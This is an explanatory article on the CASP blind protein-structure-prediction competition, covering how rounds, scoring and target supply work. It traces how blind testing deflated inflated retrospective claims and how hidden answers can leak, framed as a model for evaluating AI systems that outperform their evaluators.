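# Blind prediction competitions such as CASP as models for evaluating superhuman AI systems

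## What is a blind prediction experiment, and how does a CASP round work?

A blind prediction experiment is a test in which entrants commit to their answers before they could know the right ones. Organisers find questions that someone is about to settle by measurement, send them to entrants, lock the predictions on a fixed date, and then compare them with the measurements. The best-known example is CASP, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction, which has run every two years since 1994. Its entrants predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and related molecules. In the 2020 round, DeepMind's machine-learning system AlphaFold2 often matched the accuracy of laboratory measurement. CASP is therefore a useful case to study for anyone evaluating an AI system that is better at a task than its evaluators.

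### Proteins and how laboratories see them

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small chemical units of which cells use twenty standard kinds. Biologists call each unit a residue and the order of the units the sequence. Most chains fold into a compact shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models* gives the example of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle. Its fold leaves a small pocket that holds an iron-containing molecule, and the shape of the pocket lets the iron pick up and release oxygen. Many proteins work only when joined with other chains in a complex. The Scientist's *AlphaFold Can Now Predict Protein Complex Structures at Scale* explains that a researcher may learn little from the shape of a single chain in such cases. The number of copies of each chain in a complex is its stoichiometry,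 a term used often in CASP.

Reading a protein's sequence is cheap because it follows from the DNA. Determining the protein's shape is slow and expensive, and researchers nearly always use one of three laboratory methods to do it.

In X-ray crystallography, researchers purify the protein, crystallize it and record how the crystal scatters a beam of X-rays. They use the scattering pattern to calculate a map of where the electrons are, then build the protein chain into that map. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) needs no crystal. Researchers freeze a thin film of protein solution so fast that the water turns glassy, image many individual molecules with an electron beam, and use software to sort the images by viewing angle and merge them into a three-dimensional map. In nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), researchers use a strong magnet and radio pulses on protein in solution to find which atomic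 nuclei lie close together, and a computer searches for shapes that fit all of those distances. Whichever method a laboratory uses, the structure it publishes is a model fitted to data and has some error, which hardly mattered while predictions were poor.

Laboratories deposit their structures in the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that the PDB holds more than 200,000 experimentally determined structures. The archive has far fewer structures of RNA than of proteins. It is also the main source of training data for prediction methods, and a structure can serve as a CASP target only before it appears there.

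### What a predictor has to go on

Few predictions start from the sequence alone. If the PDB already holds the structure of a close relative, a predictor can use it as a template, copying the overall fold and then working out where the two proteins differ. *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods* (Moult, Pedersen and colleagues, 1995) describes how the first CASP sorted its targets into three categories by how much known structures could help. In comparative modelling, the sequence clearly resembled that of a known structure, so an approximately correct fold was assured and the difficulty was in getting the details right. In threading, there was no visible resemblance, but the protein might still share a fold with a known structure, so programs tried the sequence against each known fold in turn. *Ab initio* prediction covered methods that did not rely directly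 on known structures, and the organisers were prepared to count any significant likeness to the real structure as a success.

Alignments can help even where no template exists. A multiple sequence alignment lines up the versions of a protein found in different organisms, position by position. Suppose that across hundreds of species, a change at position 20 tends to come with a change at position 85. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, because a mutation in one spoils the fit unless the other compensates. With enough such pairs, a predictor can work out the protein's shape. AlphaFold relies heavily on these alignments and has trouble when they lack such paired changes. For instance, an antibody and the molecule it attacks have not evolved together as partners. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues,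 2026), an overview of the 2024 round, CASP16, gives this as the likely reason why antibody complexes remained difficult.

### Blind tests, held-out sets and retrospective benchmarks

Developers usually test a machine-learning model by training it on most of the available data and scoring it on the rest, called the held-out test set. Because the developer has both parts, there is room for honest error as well as cheating. A developer who repeatedly adjusts the model after looking at the test score has in effect fitted the model to the test set too. With proteins, a random split of the PDB also puts close relatives in both parts, so the training data contain templates for the test cases.

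A retrospective benchmark is a fixed set of cases, usually shared by many developers, whose answers were public before anyone built or ran the method. Careful benchmarks split the cases by date, so that a method trains on structures deposited before a cutoff and is tested only on later ones. This is a real improvement, but outsiders still have to trust that the developer kept later data out of training, and they cannot see how many versions the developer tried before choosing one to report.

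In a blind test, predictors cannot see the answer or try again. Moult and his colleagues held that blind testing was the only objective way to find out how useful prediction methods were. They also noted that predictors had to risk their reputations in public, and that four of those the organisers considered key to the *ab initio* category did not take part.

Blind testing has drawbacks, which the 1995 paper acknowledges. One or two targets cannot establish the quality of a method, some entrants may have tried harder than others, and the results were a snapshot that would have looked quite different a year earlier or later. A retrospective set, by contrast, can hold thousands of cases, and anyone can rerun it at any time. A blind target may also closely resemble a structure already in the PDB, and a predictor who copies that structure will score well without showing much predictive skill.

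### A round from start to finish

The 2026 round, CASP17, began with the organisers asking crystallographers, cryo-EM groups and NMR spectroscopists for structures that they were about to finish, or had finished but not yet made public. Under CASP's *Target Submission Instructions*, a laboratory that offers a structure must not reveal it for at least four weeks, whether in a preprint, a conference abstract or a picture on a web page. A laboratory already depositing its structure in the PDB can mark it as a CASP target, and the archive then delays the release, currently by eight weeks. In return, CASP invites the providers to co-author papers in a special journal issue.

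The organisers have become more selective about targets. Their rule of thumb for 2026 was that a structure was probably not worth submitting if AlphaFold3, the 2024 successor to AlphaFold2, could already model it well. They wanted antibody complexes, drug-like molecules bound to proteins, RNA and DNA without known relatives, molecules that take several shapes, and difficult proteins such as very large or viral ones. This is sensible for a test meant to find weaknesses, but it makes a CASP17 average a poor guide to how a method performs on typical proteins. A fall in scores between rounds may also reflect only harder targets.

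CASP (2026) opened registration on 31 March, began testing its connections to the servers (entrants that predict automatically, with no human intervention) on 13 April, and scheduled the first targets for the week of 27 April and the last for 31 July. For each target the predictors receive the sequence and a little context. According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, expert groups, who may apply their own judgement as well as any program, usually have two weeks, while servers typically have 72 hours. A team may submit up to five models. ("Model" in this field means a predicted structure, not the program that produced it.)

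CASP's *Target List* (2026) includes a complex that was released twice, first without its stoichiometry (the number of copies of each chain) and then with it. Target M1439, an intron (a stretch of RNA cut out of a longer one) bound to a protein, was released on 13 July with its stoichiometry listed as unknown. Servers had until 16 July and expert groups until 27 July. On 27 July CASP released the complex again as M2439, this time disclosing that it has one copy of each chain, and set new deadlines of 30 July and 10 August. Comparing a group's two attempts shows how far it depended on being told the number of copies, which a working biologist often does not know. In CASP16, the first round to withhold this information, many groups found the right stoichiometry for about 70 per cent of targets, usually by looking at related complexes.

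For protein complexes, CASP gives every group a large set of AlphaFold-based models three days into the second stage, generated by a team called MassiveFold. In 2024 these sets, of about 8,040 models per target, helped some of the weaker groups but did not generally bring predictions closer to the experimental structures. Some entrants estimate the accuracy of other groups' models instead of predicting structures, and they get two days to do this after the second stage closes.

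CASP sometimes has to cancel a target. It released M1370 on 4 June 2026 and cancelled it the next day because another group's structure had become public.

The organisers often receive the reference structures, which assessors use to score the predictions, after laboratories have proposed the targets. For CASP17 the structures were due by 1 September. In slides introducing CASP16, the organiser Andriy Kryshtafovych reported that laboratories typically provide 40 to 50 per cent of the structures when they propose the targets. In 2024 they provided only about 20 per cent, and the last structure arrived on 15 September. For most targets that year, the organisers could not have leaked the answer at the time of the proposal because they did not have it. Some structures never arrive, and CASP16 cancelled three targets for this reason.

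CASP planned to close the 2026 modelling season on 31 August but declared it over as of 11 September. Independent assessors judge the predictions, with a separate team for each broad category, and CASP bars them from predicting in the part they judge. They build on criteria from earlier rounds and may add new ones. Entrants must describe their methods in an abstract, and those who do not are given no talk at the conference and no recognition from the assessors.

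The conference took place in Rome, and CASP promised to post the results one day before it opened. On 30 November, 毛 and 杨 (2026) wrote in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin had won several first places, including those for single proteins and immune complexes. Their source was the supercomputer centre, so the claim needs checking against the assessors' papers, which take time to appear. The journal issue with the CASP16 assessments is dated January 2026, thirteen months after that round's conference.

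### How close is close? GDT_TS

The score that CASP has long used for single proteins is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. It represents each residue by one point, the position of its central carbon atom. A program lays the predicted chain over the reference structure and counts how many points land near their proper places. It does this for four cutoffs, 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms, looking each time for the placement that brings the most residues within the cutoff. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre; neighbouring points along the chain lie about 3.8 ångströms apart.) If P₁ is the percentage of residues within 1 ångström, and so on, then

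GDT_TS = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

If a predicted structure for a 150-residue protein has 84 residues within 1 ångström of their reference positions, 117 within 2, 138 within 4 and 144 within 8, the percentages are 56, 78, 92 and 96. The GDT_TS is their average, 80.5. The other six residues, perhaps a loose tail, are more than 8 ångströms away and add nothing to the score.

The cutoffs limit how much such a tail can lower the score. If the other 144 residues matched perfectly and the six in the tail were each 30 ångströms off, GDT_TS would be 96. The more familiar root-mean-square deviation, which squares every error before averaging, would be 6 ångströms, which would suggest a bad prediction of the whole protein. But GDT_TS gives the same score to a residue that is 9 ångströms off as to one that is 90 off. It also ignores the side chains, the parts in which amino acids differ from one another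 and which determine much of a protein's chemistry.

A hinge between two rigid parts of a protein causes a different problem. If the predicted angle is slightly wrong, no single placement of the prediction fits both parts. The organisers therefore split some targets into smaller "evaluation units" and score each separately. CASP16 had 54 units for single proteins, 42 of them complete proteins. The best prediction for each unit now typically scores above 90, and Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that for most proteins the remaining gap is largely due to experimental error.

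### From 24 targets to 101

The 2024 round was far larger than the 1994 round, with 128,161 submissions (CASP, 2024). Kryshtafovych and colleagues give the numbers of groups and targets for the 2024 round.

| | CASP1 (1994) | CASP16 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Research groups | 35 | 110, with 200 methods |
| Targets | 33 collected, 24 with predictions | 101 |
| Submissions | about 130 | 128,161 |

The last row somewhat overstates the growth. Groups send up to five models per target, CASP releases many targets more than once, and about 45,000 of the 2024 submissions concerned drug-like molecules from pharmaceutical companies' collections, which the figure of 101 does not count individually. Even so, the 48,191 submissions for single protein chains alone are several hundred times the 1994 total, while the number of targets grew about fourfold. Computers can produce almost unlimited predictions,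 but each target still takes substantial laboratory work, and sixteen rounds have produced only about 1,300 targets. The number of entrants is still rising, with 269 registered groups listed partway through the 2026 season (CASP, 2026), up from 209 in 2024.

### The laboratory as judge

To judge a predicted protein fold, a CASP assessor needs a sound measurement of the structure, a sensible way to compare two sets of coordinates, and confidence that the predictor had not seen the measurement. No assessor can tell by looking whether a predicted fold of several hundred residues is right to within an ångström or two. An essay examiner, by contrast, must be able to recognise a good answer, and one who knows less than the candidate can be fooled by fluent writing. CASP compares every model of a protein with the same measured atomic positions, however convincing the model looks. This method requires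 a fact that can be measured, and somebody able to measure it within months.

General-purpose AI models are also beginning to work on proteins. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's latest models matched or outperformed specialised ones on most of the protein tasks tested, though predicting a complete structure remained a clear weakness. OpenAI ran these computational tests on its own models. It also tested some of the designs in a laboratory with Onava, and found evidence that proteins based on GPT‑6.2's designs attached to their intended targets in five cases, although specialised models had helped to supply the sequences and pick the candidates.

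## Which claims did blind testing deflate?

In the late 1980s and early 1990s, papers announcing a method for the "prediction" of protein structure usually reported how often its results agreed with structures that were already public. Benner, Cannarozzi and colleagues, in *Bona Fide Predictions of Protein Secondary Structure* (1997), called this retrodiction. They wrote that over several decades, methods that did well in such tests did worse on new proteins, and that by the early 1990s many experimental biochemists assumed this would always happen. Blind tests have since confirmed much of that suspicion, though in some cases they have shown it to be wrong.

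### How a retrospective score comes out too high

The simplest cause of an inflated score is that the test proteins resemble those used to build the method. The popular methods of the 1970s and 1980s predicted secondary structure, meaning whether each stretch of the chain coils into a helix, lies extended as a strand, or does neither. They relied on how often each amino acid occurs in each shape in known structures, so they depended on which proteins' structures laboratories happened to have solved. Benner and colleagues note that nine folds made up more than 30 per cent of the structures in the 1994 database and that, anecdotally, the methods did better on common folds than on rare ones. A test set drawn from the same database would hide that weakness.

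Tuning on the test set raises the score even when no case resembles another. Suppose a developer tries twenty versions of a method, each of which is right 70 per cent of the time, on the same 100 cases. Chance alone gives the scores a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of the twenty will score about 79 on average. The developer publishes that score, but the method scores only about 70 on the next 100 cases. With 1,000 test cases the best version would score only about 73, so small test sets inflate scores the most, and early protein test sets were very small. Samudrala and Levitt (2002), in *A comprehensive analysis of 40 blind protein structure predictions*, recall that developers had tuned *ab initio* methods extensively on a few proteins and that these methods failed on new types of sequence.

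In comparative modelling, published results usually came from a much easier task than real prediction, because the program was given part of the answer. Researchers took the target's measured structure, removed the side chains or one loop of the backbone, and had the program rebuild the missing part with everything else in exactly the right place. In real prediction, the program has only the backbone of a related protein, which is slightly wrong everywhere.

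Authors also choose which cases to show, and they can improve a prediction once they know the answer. Samudrala and Levitt guarded against selective reporting by analysing all 40 of their predictions from the 2000 round, including the six of 29 template-based predictions that they rated as failures. Their picture of successful *ab initio* models nevertheless includes one "postdiction". The model they had submitted for that protein used a guess at the secondary structure that was only 60 per cent accurate. Afterwards they rebuilt it with the correct secondary structure, which had been available to every entrant, and matched 70 residues to within 5.3 ångströms. They labelled it clearly, but a reader could not have told it from the real predictions without the label.

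### The adenylate kinase contest of 1974

Twenty years before CASP, the crystallographer G. E. Schulz tried a way round these problems. He had just completed the X-ray structure of the enzyme adenylate kinase, and he asked researchers to submit predictions of its secondary structure, which he would publish with the measured result. In *Comparison of predicted and experimentally determined secondary structure of adenyl kinase*, Schulz, Barry and colleagues (1974) cited nineteen publications on prediction schemes and said that they wanted to show directly how well such methods worked.

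One of the entries came from Peter Chou and Gerald Fasman, who had counted amino acids in 15 proteins of known structure. In 1987, Fasman recalled that they had finished first or joint first on helices, strands and turns. He put the method's accuracy at about 80 per cent. The contest seemed to vindicate retrospective testing. Benner and colleagues name the first contest of this kind, presumably this one, as the notable exception in an otherwise disappointing series.

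But the contest covered a single protein, and Fasman, who was a contestant, reports the placing without the scores. In the 1980s biologists routinely published a prediction from Chou–Fasman or a rival method, GOR, with each new protein sequence. Nishikawa and Ooi combined the two methods to make predictions for ten proteins whose structures were not yet known. Benner and colleagues later compared these predictions with the measured structures and judged them useless for building a three-dimensional model, because they too often mistook strands for helices and vice versa.

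### What the first CASP found

By 1992, the editors of *Trends in Biochemical Sciences* were joking that predicting folds was "more a matter for soothsayers than scientists", while other researchers were announcing that they had solved the folding problem. Samudrala and Levitt say these claims of success were part of the motive for CASP, because the solutions had brought no tangible benefits and most depended strongly on the test set.

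In *Blindfold predictions*, a notice to crystallographers, Moult wrote that methods were advancing rapidly and asked for structures near completion to test them on. A pilot request to 12 laboratories had produced six candidates, and he hoped for about ten in each category. After the first round, in *A Large-Scale Experiment to Assess Protein Structure Prediction Methods*, he and his colleagues wrote that the methods had "apparently" been advancing rapidly, and that the experiment was meant to find out what they could currently do. They concluded that anyone who claimed that an algorithm had predictive ability should have to demonstrate it in a blind test.

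Comparative modelling, which was supposed to be the easy category, drew 34 predictions on seven targets. Samudrala and Levitt call the result an eye-opener. Many models went wrong at the first step, the alignment, which matches residues of the target to residues of the template. If the match is off by a few positions, that whole stretch is modelled in the wrong place and later refinement cannot fix it. Entrants also struggled with side chains and with loops that differ between related proteins. Samudrala and Levitt describe their own results as mediocre, with about half the side chains pointing the right way and short loops off by about 3 ångströms even where the alignment was sound. By the second round, in 1996, they had about 75 per cent of side chains right and short loops accurate to about 1 ångström. They credit the improvement to checking alignments by hand and to a new way of handling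 parts of a protein that shift together.

Threading, the matching of sequences to known folds, drew 66 predictions and did better than its reputation suggested. For Samudrala and Levitt, the highlights of the round were the recognition of threading as a viable method and the success of neural networks at predicting secondary structure. Threading was newer than comparative modelling and had less of a published record to live up to.

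The *ab initio* category, with 29 predictions, fell furthest short of published claims. Except for very small fragments, the programs could not search the possible shapes well enough or pick out the ones close to the real structure. Some leading groups had stayed away, but later rounds suggest that their absence did not hide better methods. In 1996 the results were almost unchanged apart from one small protein, which a group modelled to within 6 ångströms. In 1998 several groups reached that accuracy, which is enough to show the rough path of the chain, for stretches of about 60 residues.

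Moult and colleagues thought the failures were the most valuable part of the experiment. They asked every invited predictor to write about what had gone wrong and why, and warned readers not to use the results to condemn or praise particular groups.

Benner and colleagues describe a few blind predictions from the same years that independent judges found "remarkably accurate", and argue that these changed biochemists' opinions in a way that no retrospective test could have. For one CASP1 target, 6-phospho-β-D-galactosidase, predictors compared related sequences and correctly inferred that the core was a barrel of eight repeated strand-and-helix units. The prediction scored only about 65 per cent on a standard residue-by-residue measure, because the protein also contained extra segments outside that core. Benner and colleagues favour this kind of analysis, so they had an interest in the example,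 but the predictors had committed to the barrel before anyone published the structure.

### RNA after AlphaFold2

After AlphaFold2's success with single proteins, CASP added an RNA category in 2022, hoping that deep learning would work as well there. RNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical units, called bases, and folds largely by pairing them. Deep learning's main rivals were older programs inspired by physics.

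Deep learning did not look effective in 2022, but there were too few targets to be sure. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that 42 targets in 2024 led to the same conclusion. Almost all models were poor when the PDB held no template, the best deep-learning entries did no better than the traditional programs, and there was no visible improvement between the rounds. The best group, Vfold, combined a traditional method with deep learning and did better than the public AlphaFold3 server.

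The models correctly predicted most of the standard pairs, which hold the double-helical stretches together, but missed most of the irregular pairs. For target R1205, the closest model would have looked good to a reader who checked only the helices, but it contained none of the six irregular pairs in the experimental structure and included one that does not exist.

The laboratories that supplied the structures also write, in *Functional Relevance of CASP16 Nucleic Acid Predictions as Evaluated by Structure Providers*, that the accuracy of RNA and DNA prediction lags far behind that of proteins. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the most likely reason is a shortage of training data, since the PDB released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024. If they are right, the gap could close as laboratories solve more RNA structures.

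### Drug molecules: familiar and unfamiliar

Most drugs are small molecules, called ligands, that attach to a protein. Researchers want to predict a ligand's pose (where it sits and in what shape) and its affinity (how tightly it binds). "Co-folding" programs such as AlphaFold3 predict the protein and ligand together, whereas older docking programs fit the ligand into a protein structure supplied by the user. Co-folding programs have typically scored well on PoseBusters, a retrospective benchmark that AlphaFold3's developers also used.

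CASP16 tested predicted ligand poses against 229 unpublished structures, nearly all from the pharmaceutical companies Roche and Idorsia. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16*, scored the poses from 0 to 1 by how well the distances between ligand and protein atoms matched the experiment. They ran AlphaFold3 and the docking program AutoDock Vina afterwards as controls, so the AlphaFold3 result is not blind, although they checked that the program had not trained on data unavailable to the entrants.

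| Protein | Structures | AlphaFold3 (control) | Best entrant (ClusPro) | AutoDock Vina (control) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autotaxin | 189 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| Mpro (coronavirus protease) | 20 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Chymase | 17 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| Cathepsin G | 2 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| All | 229 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The total of 229 includes one structure of a fifth protein, WDR55. AlphaFold3 beat every entrant overall. Its figure for Mpro is low partly because the assessors got no result for four ligands that bond chemically to the protein, and scored them as zero. Vina might have done better if the assessors had tuned it.

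Whether 0.80 is good enough depends on the use. AlphaFold3's median error was just over 1 ångström, and its average was nearly 2 because some poses were badly wrong. Computational researchers usually count anything within 2.5 ångströms as a success. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that a chemist choosing the next compound to make would accept that threshold. They suggest 1 ångström, which only about half of the AlphaFold3 results would meet.

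Affinity prediction was much worse. For every pair of compounds, the assessors checked whether a prediction ranked the tighter binder first. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total, so random guessing gives about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best entrant reached 0.42, which corresponds to about 71 per cent of pairs in the right order, or 0.39 when the assessors left out 18 affinities that had already been published. Because measured affinities contain errors, the assessors estimated that a perfect method would score only about 0.73. Ranking the compounds by molecular weight did almost as well as the best entry.

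Giving the entrants the experimental structures in a second stage did not help, so poor poses were probably not the main problem. The best results from an earlier series of blind drug-design challenges averaged 0.48, and the CASP16 result was no better. But no entrant used the slow physical simulations that had done particularly well in the last of those challenges, so CASP16 did not test them.

Although these poses were blind, they were mostly familiar, because the PDB already held many structures of the same proteins with similar ligands, and all the leading entrants used them. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026; first circulated in 2025) measures how much familiarity matters, using a retrospective benchmark called Runs N' Poses. The benchmark contains 2,600 protein–ligand structures that the PDB released after the training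 cutoff of AlphaFold3 and three similar programs. The researchers compared each structure with the most similar one in the training data, judging similarity by both the binding pocket and the ligand's position in it. All four programs succeeded more often as the similarity rose, and the researchers concluded that the programs largely memorise poses.

The *Runs N' Poses* study also checked whether the unfamiliar cases were simply harder. A docking program, given the protein in its measured, ligand-bound shape, put the ligand back about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data. For the most familiar cases, copying the pose from the nearest training structure worked almost as well as AlphaFold3. About 87 per cent of the PoseBusters cases scored above 50 out of 100 for similarity to the training data, which explains much of why the published scores were so high. A date cutoff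 had not prevented this overlap, because laboratories keep solving new structures of the same popular proteins. In a public version of the *Runs N' Poses* benchmark on Polaris, only 76 of 2,073 cases fall in the least familiar band.

Here a retrospective benchmark exposed a weakness that the blind test had largely missed. Gilson and colleagues found no link between AlphaFold3's accuracy and similarity to known structures in CASP16, but their targets came from only five proteins, four of them well studied. The fifth, WDR55, had no similar complex in the PDB. AlphaFold3 placed its ligand within 0.48 ångströms of the measured pose, an impressive result but only one case. Morehead and Cheng (2024) likewise found in their own benchmark, PoseBench, that co-folding generally beat docking but that AlphaFold3 still had difficulty with new kinds of pose.

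Some claims for co-folding have held up in prospective use. *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* compared predictions with several hundred new structures of one enzyme, many with ligands unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold3 put 94 per cent of the ligands in the right part of the binding site, compared with 83 per cent for a docking program. This is a lenient measure, and results for one enzyme don't show how the programs would do on an unfamiliar protein.

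Retrospective tests can also make a method look worse than it is. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes*, the later version of the Mac1 study, reports that earlier analyses had found AlphaFold2's protein models gave less accurate ligand poses than experimental structures did. Yet when researchers used both to search for new ligands, they found about as many with the models, and of similar quality. The paper explains that a protein can take several shapes, and AlphaFold2 may have predicted a real one that differed from the shape in the crystal.

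## Where do the hidden answers come from, and how can they leak?

CASP depends on outside laboratories for its hidden answers. These laboratories are about to finish determining a structure and are willing to keep it private for a few weeks. In that time, the structure or a strong hint of it can reach predictors in several ways, and CASP has rules to guard against most of them.

### What laboratories give and get

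A laboratory can offer a target through a web form, by email, or by ticking a box when it deposits the structure in the PDB. CASP promises to reply within three days. At first the laboratory only has to supply the sequence and its expected publication date. In CASP's *Call for not-yet-released structures as candidates for protein structure predictors*, for the 2018 round, the organisers told laboratories that they need not delay publication if they gave three weeks' notice. The organisers now ask for at least a month's notice.

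Besides co-authorship, the laboratory gets a large set of predictions of its own molecule, which can help it determine the structure. Crystallographers sometimes have good diffraction data but cannot turn them into an electron density map without a roughly correct model to start from. *Target highlights in CASP14* reports that laboratories solved five of the target structures in the 2020 round with the help of CASP models. A reference structure obtained this way is not wholly independent of the predictions, although it still has to fit the diffraction data. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that in 2024 the cryo-EM assessor suggested possible improvements to three experimental structures after comparing them with the predictions.

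The laboratory may also keep its coordinates confidential after the assessment, though CASP would like to show them to the predictors before the conference. *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* (Alexander, Follonier and colleagues, 2025) still lists no PDB entry for one 2024 target, a tail fibre from a virus that infects bacteria.

### The supply in 2024

For the 2024 round, 56 research groups in 15 countries suggested 103 structures. Twenty-three American groups suggested 46 of them, and eight British groups suggested 16.

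Crystallographers supplied the vast majority of targets for most of CASP's history. *Cryo‐EM targets in CASP14* reports a cryo-EM share of 8 per cent in 2018. The 2022 figures below come from *Protein target highlights in CASP15* and the 2020 figures from the corresponding paper for that round, with the crystallography count found by subtraction.

| | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups supplying targets | 39 | 48 | 56 |
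| Targets with experimental data | 57 | 93 | 101 |
| X-ray crystallography | 47 | 62 | 48 |
| Cryo-EM | 7 | 27 | 49 |
| NMR | 3 | 4 | 2 |

The two remaining targets in 2024 were proteins made of two rigid parts joined by a flexible link. For these, the laboratories had only indirect measurements, not atomic coordinates.

Roche supplied three collections of ligand structures and Idorsia supplied one, the first CASP had obtained from drug companies. They came from projects in which chemists refine a compound step by step and solve the structure of the same protein with each new version. Roche also supplied binding strengths for 140 compounds. Gilson and colleagues count 17 for chymase and 123 for autotaxin. Entrants had about three months to work on these sets, from early May to early August. A company in no hurry to publish can probably keep its results secret for that long more easily than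 an academic group with a finished paper. However, autotaxin accounted for most of the poses, so that year's overall ligand averages mainly reflect performance on that protein.

### Early publication

The simplest leak occurs when a structure becomes public before the predictions are submitted. CASP's embargo on providers is meant to prevent this, and CASP cancels the target if information gets out anyway. In 2024 it cancelled two targets because of preprints, according to Kryshtafovych. But the embargo binds only the laboratory that offered the target. CASP withdrew the 2026 complex M1370 after a day because of a different group's publication. Cancellation also depends on someone noticing the leak, and a talk at a small meeting may leave no trace online.

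Leaks are a minor cause of cancelled targets. CASP cancelled eight in 2020 and five in 2022, all because the laboratories had not finished the structures in time. It cancelled seven in 2024, three for the same reason, two because of the preprints, one because of a wrong sequence and one because of an accidental disclosure. (The last two were single stages of targets that CASP released several times, so the seven cannot be subtracted from the 103 suggestions.) Mistakes can waste a good deal of work. On 30 August 2026, fifteen days after the deadline for predictions, CASP cancelled R2453, a piece of RNA 22 units long, because its sequence was wrong.

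### Relatives already in the archive

A target's structure may be secret while the structure of a close relative is already in the PDB. For the 2018 round, the organisers asked that targets with a usable template ideally share no more than 50 per cent of their sequence with it. In 2024, according to CASP, they prioritised proteins with low sequence identity to known ones when choosing which targets to open to expert groups. The other targets went only to servers.

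These rules reduce the problem but do not remove it, because proteins can share a fold without having visibly similar sequences. The organisers therefore search the PDB for templates again once they have the reference structure. Predictors can still use a related structure, but the search lets assessors report results separately for targets with and without one.

Targets can also be related to each other. On four consecutive days in May 2026, CASP released four mutants of the same RNA, the *Tetrahymena* ribozyme. A program that gets one of them right will probably do well on the others, so the four provide less evidence than four independent tests would.

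### Clues in the question

Until 2024, CASP told every entrant at the outset how many copies of a protein assemble together. Entrants who know that a protein assembles in threes, for example, can infer a good deal about its shape, because each copy must have surfaces that fit its neighbours.

In 2024, CASP split the prediction period into three phases. Predictors worked without the stoichiometry for the first 14 days and with it for the next 14. In the last seven days they could also use the thousands of models from MassiveFold. This kept a target open for 35 days, and each extra day increased the risk that its structure would become public before predictions closed. The shorter 2026 version usually takes four weeks.

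A target's listing may contain clues other than the number of chains. CASP released M1377, a complex of protein and RNA, on 10 June 2026 with its stoichiometry marked as unknown. When CASP released it again on 24 June, the day the first stage closed, the listing gave two copies of one chain and one of the other. It also labeled the target an ensemble, meaning that the molecule takes more than one shape. That label could reasonably have led a predictor who submitted a single shape in June to submit two in July.

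Sometimes predictors overlook a clue that CASP means them to have. Two of the 2024 targets were filaments, in which copies of a protein stack into a long fibre, and Kryshtafovych reports that practically no one paid attention to this. CASP released both again. That year it also reissued five ligand targets because it had sent out the wrong chemical formula. [VENETO] boboviz (2024), in *CASP16*, a thread on the message board of the volunteer computing project Rosetta@home, reposted the organisers' notice, which set a new deadline of 18 September. By then CASP held nearly all the reference structures, so keeping the answers to these five secret depended on the organisers as well as the laboratories.

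### Private contact

A crystallographer may share a department or a grant with a predictor. CASP asks providers to block public access to their data, but it cannot control what they say in conversation. It has more control over contact with its assessors, since it forbids entrants to approach them directly and requires questions to go through the organisers.

None of the seven cancellations in 2024 involved a private tip, though people seldom report that kind of leak. Having many targets is the better protection. If a group learned one answer and raised its GDT_TS on that target from 60 to 95, its average over the 54 evaluation units for single proteins in 2024 would rise by about 0.6 points, which would hardly matter. In a category with eight targets, the same tip would add more than four points, which could change the ranking.

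CASP's 2026 target list describes several RNA targets as products of design programs such as gRNAde. Designers aim for a particular shape, so a designer who also entered the competition would have a head start even without seeing the measured structure.

### New data and new methods during the season

The PDB adds structures every week and announces their sequences a few days ahead, which makes a weekly version of the test possible. A program retrained in July, or given a new template library then, may therefore draw on a relative of the target that was not available in May. The main countermeasure is a short prediction window. For the RNA targets that CASP reserved for servers in 2026, the window was often only two days instead of the usual three, or four for some larger molecules.

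Another reason CASP hurried the RNA predictions is that laboratories can now determine some of these structures very quickly. Given enough time, a rival laboratory could solve a structure and publish it before the predictions were due.

Methods can also change during a season. DeepMind released AlphaFold3 on 8 May 2024, a week after the first targets went out. This did not reveal any answers, but a group that adopted the program in June was using a different method than in May. The computational biologist Arne Elofsson supplied baseline predictions from AlphaFold3, which made it possible to compare each group with the program itself. According to *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, many groups integrated AlphaFold3 effectively into their own methods.

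### One target, from crystal to score

Rebecca DuBois, of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and her colleagues solved crystal structures of three antibodies that protect against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), and offered the structures to CASP for the 2024 round. Each shows an antibody bound to a stretch of about 40 residues in the middle of G, the protein the virus uses to attach to airway cells. One of the structures became target H1222.

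The organisers' schedule lists the third phase of H1222 for Wednesday 19 June 2024. If H1222 followed the 2024 timetable, the first phase would have begun on 22 May and the second on 5 June, when predictors were first given the stoichiometry. The last predictions would have been due on 26 June.

For this target, the PDB already held five structures of other antibodies bound to the same part of protein G. In those structures, one loop keeps the same shape while the rest of that part varies from antibody to antibody, and in the new crystals the rest took shapes that nobody had seen before. A predictor could look up the loop's shape, but copying an old complex would not give the right answer.

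For complexes, assessors use the interface contact score. They list the pairs of touching residues from different chains in the prediction and in the reference structure, then divide twice the number of shared pairs by the total number of pairs in the two lists. For H1222, several groups correctly modelled both the viral stretch and its contacts with the antibody, and the best entry scored 0.870 out of 1. The best score on a related target, H1223, was 0.874.

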